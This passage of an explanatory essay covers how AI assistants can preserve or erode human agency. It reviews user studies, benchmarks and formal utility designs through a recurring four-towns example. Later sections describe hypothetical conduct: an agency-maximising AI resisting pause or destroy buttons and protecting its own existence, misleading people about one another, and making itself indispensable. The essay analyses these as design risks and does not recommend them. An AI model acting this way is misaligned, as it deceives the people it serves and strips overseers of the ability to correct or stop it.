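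Real assistants must also work out whether someone has made a choice at all. *ComBodied Agents* describes an older adult who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, may be confused, or may have refused it, perhaps because of side effects. A reminder helps someone who forgot, but repeated reminders put pressure on someone who refused. The paper proposes letting people delegate routine, low-risk and reversible tasks almost completely, and suggests that high-stakes decisions may need explanation, consent or referral to another person.

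### What users approve of

If people disliked losing agency, developers could rely on user ratings to detect it. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study led by a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tests a similar idea. It defines disempowerment as forming false beliefs, or judging or acting against one's own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. For actions, the sign of that potential is a user who leaves decisions involving her values largely to the AI.

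The researchers used language models to screen the study's 1.5 million conversations, which came from one week in December 2025, and to rate the relevant ones on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". They checked the ratings against human labels, and over 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test, because a system that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones.

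The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software development. In some of the worst cases, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and sent what Claude wrote almost word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

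Visible signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have taken an action that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. When there were signs of actual harm, users who seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs still gave better ratings than average, but those who seemed to have acted or made value judgements against their own values gave much worse ones. Ratings may therefore reveal cases where people hand over agency and regret it, but miss cases where doing so impairs the judgement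 they would need to notice a problem.

However, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response. The researchers also consider a less worrying explanation, that people may have a lasting desire to defer. A further test used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies. Choosing the replies that a standard preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. On those prompts, training on that model's scores would neither correct the problem nor make it much worse.

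Under the study's definition, neither deference nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation device is not necessarily disempowered. By the same reasoning, driving the woman to A wouldn't disempower her if she understood the situation and truly wanted to go there. The study shows approval diverging from accurate beliefs and authentic choices, which is different from approval diverging from the number of goals a person can reach.

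### Testing assistants

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how assistants respond to requests that bear on a person's agency. It defines human agency as the capacity to wilfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment, and covers six behaviours that should support it. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another model scored the replies. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. In the learning tests, for example, a user asks for guidance without the answer, and a reply that gives the answer anyway loses 7 points.

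| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even at a cost in money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a major life decision to a user who asks the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
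| Encourage Learning | Helping a user work out an answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to become a user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

In the benchmark's tests of important decisions, a user asks the assistant to decide for her, gives reasons such as stress, and promises to act on the answer. An assistant that makes the decision loses points, so the scoring puts protecting her agency above respecting her wish to hand it over. The typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

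Anthropic's models did best on these tests, averaging 59.5%, and xAI's did worst, at 17.8%. But when the user had an unusual value, xAI's models scored 52.0% and Anthropic's scored 25.1%, the lowest of any developer. Anthropic's models were more likely to resist the user, which raised their scores when she tried to hand over a decision but lowered them when she had made an unusual one. An overall average would hide this difference, which supports the recommendation in *ComBodied Agents* to report several dimensions instead of a single score.

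*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agents by a profile of capacities, including setting goals, making decisions, planning and learning. A person who lets an assistant plan her trips may give up some practice in planning while still setting her own goals. A profile would record which capacity she handed over.

Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target, since some users would reasonably prefer assistants with lower scores. An experienced user may want an immediate answer based on sensible guesses instead of a clarifying question, and some people may want an AI companion. Human judges also disagreed about what supports agency. When 468 people rated a sample of 900 replies, agreement between one person's rating and the average of the others' was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The scoring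 model agreed better with the average human rating, at 0.58.

The models in that study are now old. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in conversations of up to six exchanges with simulated users. On measures of agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56.0% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9%. When one simulated user was weighing up two jobs, for example, the assistant began by recommending one of them. The models did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of tests.

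These scores don't show whether assistants have improved since 2025, because the two benchmarks use different tests. They also overstate how often ordinary users would encounter these problems, since the simulated users were instructed to persist and change tactics when the model resisted. When experts reviewed 86 of the conversations, they judged the pressure significant or extreme in 71%. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the ten models tested, also acted as the judge. In a separate check, its judgements matched the majority view of human experts 83.3% of the time.

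### How close this comes to the formal measures

None of these studies estimates attainability, empowerment or goal-attainment power. The benchmarks score what an assistant writes, regardless of what happens to the user afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* looks for effects on users, but only those visible within a single conversation. The formal measures depend on what a person could have done if she had pursued another goal, and a transcript of her pursuing one goal contains little information about that.

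Controlled trials come closer to measuring effects on people, but the existing ones haven't measured which goals people could still have reached on their own. Kirk and colleagues measured changes in people's wish for AI companionship. *Who's in Charge?* also cites a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily follow an AI's personal advice but are no better off for it in the long run.

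A trial could measure this by assigning goals at random. Participants might get tasks they wouldn't have chosen, such as planning a journey or disputing a bill, and attempt some with an assistant and some without. Their success rates would estimate how attainable each goal is. Repeating the tasks without the assistant a few months later would show whether regular users had become better or worse at doing them alone, including people who had been glad to hand them over.

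## How can agency enter an AI's utility function?

Even if trials like these gave designers a measure of agency they trusted, they would still have to decide how an AI should weigh agency against its task. Mitelut and colleagues suggested optimising agency explicitly. Designers can do this by adding agency to the task score, forbidding actions that reduce agency, ranking agency above the task, or making it the only objective.

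The next table applies each of these to the woman who wants to go to town A. "Task" is her chance of getting what she wants today, and "agency" is the sum of the four towns' attainabilities.

| Form | What the assistant maximises | Choice among LEAVE, DRIVE and REPAIR | Choice if it can also OFFER a lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w × task + agency | REPAIR if w is below 11, DRIVE if above | REPAIR if w is below 3.5, OFFER if above |
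| Constraint | Task, using only actions that make no town harder to reach | REPAIR | OFFER |
| Priority order | Agency, with the task deciding ties | REPAIR | REPAIR |
| Agency alone | Agency | REPAIR | REPAIR |

### A weighted sum

In 2023 Mitelut and his co-authors proposed a utility function that adds expected human approval to a term for agency. If the woman approves whenever she gets today's wish, a version for the four towns is

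U(a) = w × P(wish | a) + Σ C(g, a),

where P(wish | a) is her chance of getting the wish after action a, C(g, a) is the attainability of town g, and w is the weight on approval. DRIVE scores w + 1 and REPAIR scores 0.8w + 3.2, so DRIVE wins once w exceeds 11.

That threshold depends on how designers define the agency term. It drops to 2.75 if they average attainability instead of summing it, and rises to 35 if they list ten towns with equally good roads instead of four. A weight therefore means little until designers fix the list of goals and the unit of agency.

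Mitelut and his co-authors held that no gain need outweigh a loss of agency. A weighted sum can achieve this for a particular loss. With w = 10, for example, the assistant never drives the woman to A, because approval can't rise enough to outweigh three closed roads. But with the same weight, raising her chance of getting today's wish by 0.02 outweighs a loss of 0.1 in total attainability. For any positive w, a gain in approval can outweigh a small enough loss of agency.

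A heavier penalty for losses raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. With the repaired formula K″ as the agency term, which subtracts λ times whatever the person loses, DRIVE scores highest once w exceeds 11 + 7.5λ. With the original K′, which doesn't penalize the complete loss of a goal, the threshold is 11.

Even a small weight on agency prevents pointless losses. OFFER and DRIVE both take the woman to A if she wants to go there, but OFFER leaves the other roads open, so it scores 1.5 more at every w.

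Weighted sums can also miss reasonable compromises. Suppose the assistant could strengthen the road to A with stones from the other three roads, so that she reaches A with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.35. Someone might well prefer this to both DRIVE and REPAIR. But when w = 11, it scores 11.85 while the other two each score 12, and at any other weight one of them beats it by a wider margin. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* is one of several works on this kind of problem in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a system learns from several separate rewards.

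### A constraint

Designers could instead tell the assistant to maximise her chance of getting today's wish, using only actions for which

C(g, a) ≥ C(g, LEAVE) for every town g.

This excludes DRIVE and NARROW however much she wants to go to A, but it doesn't reward the assistant for increasing her agency. If the road to A never failed, the assistant would have no reason to repair the other three.

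A strict constraint can also rule out almost every action. Suppose an action makes each of 20 goals slightly easier or harder to attain, independently and with equal probability. The chance that none becomes harder is about one in a million. If a storm will destroy a road whatever the AI does, there may be no permissible action.

Heitzig and Potham describe a looser rule for an AI that otherwise serves whoever is using it. The rule permits an action if the resulting future is at least as good, in terms of people's combined power, as one in which that power stays at today's level forever. It can therefore allow temporary losses. With a discount factor of 0.9 and their other settings at 1, it allows a plan that lowers a person's power by one bit for three steps and then raises it permanently to one bit above its starting level, but forbids the same plan if the loss lasts four steps. This rule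 too can be impossible to satisfy if power is going to fall anyway.

Mitelut and his co-authors suggested checking an AI's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. The constraints would then come from a widely endorsed document instead of an AI developer. The Declaration bans slavery and protects freedom of movement. It also protects the freedom to hold opinions without interference, which an assistant might violate by talking the woman into wanting only A.

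However, the Declaration's articles are too general to settle most cases. It is unclear whether closing the road to B for a day would violate freedom of movement. The Declaration allows laws to limit rights to protect other people's rights, public order and the general welfare, and someone has to interpret these terms. An assistant could also reduce a person's agency without violating any article, for example by guiding her everywhere until she forgets the way.

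### A priority order

A strict priority order is also called lexicographic because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The assistant prefers action a to action b if a gives the woman more agency, or if both give her equal agency and a is better for the task.

No gain in the task can then outweigh any loss of agency, which is what Mitelut and his co-authors wanted. But the task hardly ever affects the choice, because exact ties in agency are rare. Suppose one way of repairing the roads gives her a 0.8 chance of reaching each of the four towns, and another gives her 0.7 for A and 0.84 for each of the others. The totals are 3.2 and 3.22, so the assistant picks the second, even if she is ill and the only hospital is in A.

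Designers can soften this by putting agency first only until it reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, the assistant could offer her the lift to A. But it would have no reason to preserve agency above that level, except to break ties.

Vamplew, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, had already worked with three colleagues on applying multi-objective reinforcement learning to low-impact agents, which are AI systems designed to limit their side effects. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) cites their 2021 paper on this. Keeping the objectives separate lets designers either rank them by priority or add them together.

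Researchers differ on how reliably a system can learn to follow a lexicographic order of objectives. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presented a family of algorithms and proved that they converge to policies that respect the order. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) described the few existing approaches as heuristics without guarantees, some of which fail to reach the goal.

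Thresholds may explain part of the disagreement. The usual method, based on the Bellman equation, builds the best plan from the best plans for each possible next state. With a threshold, the best plan from the next state can depend on how much agency the woman has had so far, which the state may not include.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) adds that priority orders are appropriate only when people would refuse any trade-off between the objectives, which may be uncommon. It suggests using them for safety guardrails, such as keeping an AI inside a restricted test environment. Agency is a less obvious candidate, since people often give up small amounts of it.

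### Five ranked values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, approximates a priority order with a weighted sum. The sum has five terms, from the most to the least important:

1. waiting for a person's approval before acting;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. having little impact, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation;
5. doing the task.

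The task's utility has to stay between −B and B, and each weight has to be large enough to dominate what comes below it. For example, the weight on low impact must satisfy

α₄ > (2B / |c|) × α₅,

where α₅ is the weight on the task and |c| is a number between 0 and 1. The task can never change the total by more than 2Bα₅, so it can't make up for an impact penalty of |c| or more. It might still make up for a smaller one. A weighted sum can therefore approximate the claim that no gain outweighs a loss of agency if the gains have a maximum and designers accept that very small losses may go unprotected.

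Human agency is not one of the five values. If the designers used the woman's four towns to measure impact, the assistant would favour LEAVE, because low impact ranks above the task and attainable utility preservation penalises even repairs.

Nayebi also calculates how errors in the learned terms affect safety. For a single decision, the probability of a violation is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

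where C adds up the reciprocals of three safety margins. If each margin is 1 and each error is 0.01, the limit is 15%.

The guarantee for a series of decisions doesn't cover an AI that plans far ahead. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, while M is more than 4α₄ because each of the first three weights is larger than α₄. The low-impact margin can therefore meet the requirement only if γ is below 1/9, so the AI must value a reward one step later at less than a ninth of an immediate one.

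### Agency as the only objective

Heitzig and Potham leave out the task altogether. They start from each person's goal-attainment power, combine it across people into a total P, and define long-term power as

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ × 2^(−ηP_u))^ρ],

where P_u is the total u steps from now, the sum runs over all future steps, and E is the average over what might happen. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. Higher values of η and ρ make the AI more averse to uneven power over time and to uncertainty.

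With one person and the inequality setting at 1, P is her own power in bits. Suppose γ is 0.9 and η and ρ are 1. Having 1 bit in each of two steps gives L = 0.07, while having 0 bits and then 3 gives −0.15, even though the total is higher. The measure also penalizes gambles. Over a single step, an even chance of 0 or 3 bits counts as 0.83 bits, less than 1 bit for certain.

The AI doesn't always take the action that is best for L. It chooses action a with probability proportional to

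2^(β × Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the long-term power it expects after a, adjusted for risk, and β sets how strongly it favours better actions. This is soft maximisation. In the four-towns example, counting home as a goal and looking only one step ahead, Q is 1 bit for LEAVE, 0 for DRIVE and 1.83 for REPAIR.

| β | LEAVE | DRIVE | REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 54% |
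| 5 | 5.3% | 0.17% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.0003% | 99.7% |

In their 2025 grid experiment, Heitzig and Potham raised β from 1 to 5 during training. An assistant with β = 5 would drive the woman to A on about one day in 600, which gives a 45% chance of doing so at least once in a year. That risk might be tolerable for a single trip, but not for an irreversible action.

The number of bad actions also matters. If the assistant had 1,000 actions that were each as bad as DRIVE, it would take one of them 62% of the time at β = 5. Designers who use soft maximisation therefore have to be careful about how they divide behaviour into separate actions.

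### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham expect even an assistant with no task to follow instructions, because people who can direct an AI can attain more goals. If the assistant's car could reach all four towns and it promised to drive the woman wherever she asked, she could be certain of reaching whichever town she chose, or of staying at home. That gives her 2.32 bits, more than repairing the roads does, and it also gets her to A if she wants to go there.

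They prove a general result about such promises. Suppose a perfectly rational person thinks the AI might do anything it hasn't ruled out. An AI that always takes the best action can then do no better than commit, before she acts, to the plan it would have followed anyway. Knowing the plan helps her make her own. The proof covers one person and an AI that maximises fully, whereas the proposed AI maximises softly.

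The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In their model, a person orders A or B and has to give the same order k times in all before the AI acts. Each time, she makes a mistake with probability ε, and if her orders disagree she starts again. The best k is the one that maximises

γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)),

where γ is now the person's discount factor. With an error rate of 10% and γ = 0.99, this is 0.891 for one order, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three. The AI therefore waits for two orders, the original and one confirmation, which cuts the chance of a wrong result from 10% to 1.2%. The 2025 version had said that the AI would ask back twice, but two is the total number of orders.

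The number of confirmations doesn't always rise with the error rate. At 1% the AI acts on the first order, and at 40% it waits for three. At 50% the AI again acts on the first order, because her orders carry no information and confirmation would only cause delay.

The AI would usually accept a pause button but not a destroy button. A working pause button adds one bit to a person's power because it gives her another choice. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if she has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, the AI keeps the button when the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11.

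This calculation doesn't match the definition of L, which makes a person's bits an exponent, as in 2^(−100). The proof instead raises the number of bits to a power, as in 100^(−1). Under the definition, with η and the setting for inequality both at 1, the AI keeps the pause button only if the chance of a pause is below about 1/(2ᵈ − 1), where d is the number of bits that a pause would take away. For 10 bits, that is about 1 in 1,000. An AI that helps people a great deal would therefore be much less willing to let them pause it than the published figures suggest.

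The exponents also make the AI less willing to accept destruction. If it is almost never paused and γ is 0.99, then under the published approximation it keeps the destroy button when the chance of destruction at each step is below about 1 in 1,100. With the exponents, that limit drops to about 1 in 400,000.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make their goals harder to attain. Suppose the woman and her neighbour would each help maintain a shared road only if they expected the other to do most of the work. An assistant could raise L by falsely telling each of them that the other had promised to do so, because the road would then improve.

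As a remedy, they suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI itself predicts. The AI would then have a reason to share its predictions. But the penalty needs a weight, so a large enough gain in power could still outweigh it. The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so the assistant could still mislead the woman about the roads.

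### Errors in the measure

All four forms depend on estimates of agency, and an AI that looks for the action with the highest estimate will tend to choose one it has overrated. Suppose 100 actions are equally good, and the AI's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The highest estimate will be too high by about 1.25 bits on average, or about 2.4 bits if there are a million actions.

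Other errors come from what a measure leaves out. Most of the measures don't reflect it when an assistant persuades the woman to want only A. An AI that strongly maximised one of them could accept a lot of such persuasion in return for a tiny improvement in the roads.

A priority order is especially vulnerable to errors in measuring agency, because even a spurious difference of 0.001 overrides any difference in task performance. Under a constraint, the AI has a reason to look for harmful actions that the constraint wrongly permits. In a weighted sum, an error has to be large enough to outweigh the task, which offers some protection when the task and agency conflict.

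Heitzig and Potham propose soft maximisation partly for this reason. It protects against small errors, but overrating an action by 2 bits still multiplies its odds by 2^(2β), which is 1,024 when β is 5. Lowering β to 1 reduces this factor to 4, but the assistant would then also follow correct estimates less closely, and would drive the woman to A on 15% of days.

They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of the world or of human behaviour. An assistant that overestimated how well people cope with long menus, for example, could give itself credit for confusing them. Path-specific objectives might remove an AI's motive to influence its list of goals, but they wouldn't correct mistakes already in the list. Heitzig and Potham call for independent red-teaming of the whole system, in which outsiders try to make it fail. Such tests can find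 faults but can't show that none remain, and a more capable AI may find actions the testers didn't think of.

### The cost of forecasting

Measuring long-term agency requires forecasting what each person could achieve under each possible goal, as well as what will happen. The number of cases grows very quickly. Ten people on a grid of 25 squares can be arranged in about 95 trillion ways, and calculating L exactly would require evaluating every person's goals in each arrangement.

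For larger problems, Heitzig and Potham propose learning from simulated experience in two phases. The AI first learns how people would act under each goal, then learns its own policy and people's power together. They expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less sure of the second, because changing the AI's policy changes what people can attain, which changes the best policy. Their experiment with the locked door was too small to show whether the second phase converges reliably.

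Approximation can also affect the value judgments built into the measure. L can be calculated step by step from its values at later states only if ρ, which controls aversion to uncertainty, is exactly 1. Designers who choose ρ = 1 for that reason are basing how much risk the AI may take with people's power on ease of calculation.

A limited check may be more practical than a full forecast. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible AI and environment, whether the AI will ever violate a set of safety conditions. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and no program can do that. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible but would miss a loss of agency that appears later, such as a skill that fades over several years. Checking for violations of specific rights would avoid adding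 up everyone's options, but the AI would still have to predict whether its actions might lead to a violation.

### Making itself indispensable

If a measure counts what people can do with an AI's help, the AI can score well by making that help hard to replace. A weighted sum that includes the measure rewards this directly. A constraint against reducing anyone's agency could forbid the AI from withdrawing its help, and a priority order that ranks agency above the AI's task could make it resist being switched off, however much that interferes with its task. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that maximises L to protect its own existence.

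An AI might also gain power without seeking it. They give the example of an AI that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only it can understand. People become more powerful, but the AI gains more. They say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people lose nothing. But it could make the AI harder to replace or overrule later.

Their remedy is to make the AI plan as if it might fail, which requires a figure for the risk. In one version, the AI assumes that its probability of ceasing to work at each step is greater than 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, that is more than 1%, so the AI would expect to last fewer than 100 steps on average. Assuming that it might turn against people would also give the AI a reason to leave them a way to stop it.

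The assumed risk has to be large enough to change what the AI does. In the earlier choice between guiding the woman and teaching her the way, an assistant that looked only one day ahead would have to assume a chance of failure above 4.8% before it taught her. A real assistant might be far more reliable than that, so designers would have to make it plan with a figure they knew was false. If they set the figure too high, the assistant would withhold useful help to prepare her for an unlikely failure.

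Nayebi's ranking addresses a different part of the problem by putting deference and a working off switch above everything else. People could then switch the AI off even if doing so reduced their agency. But the switch would be of little use to a woman who had forgotten the way to every town, so designers would still need to protect her ability to manage without the assistant.
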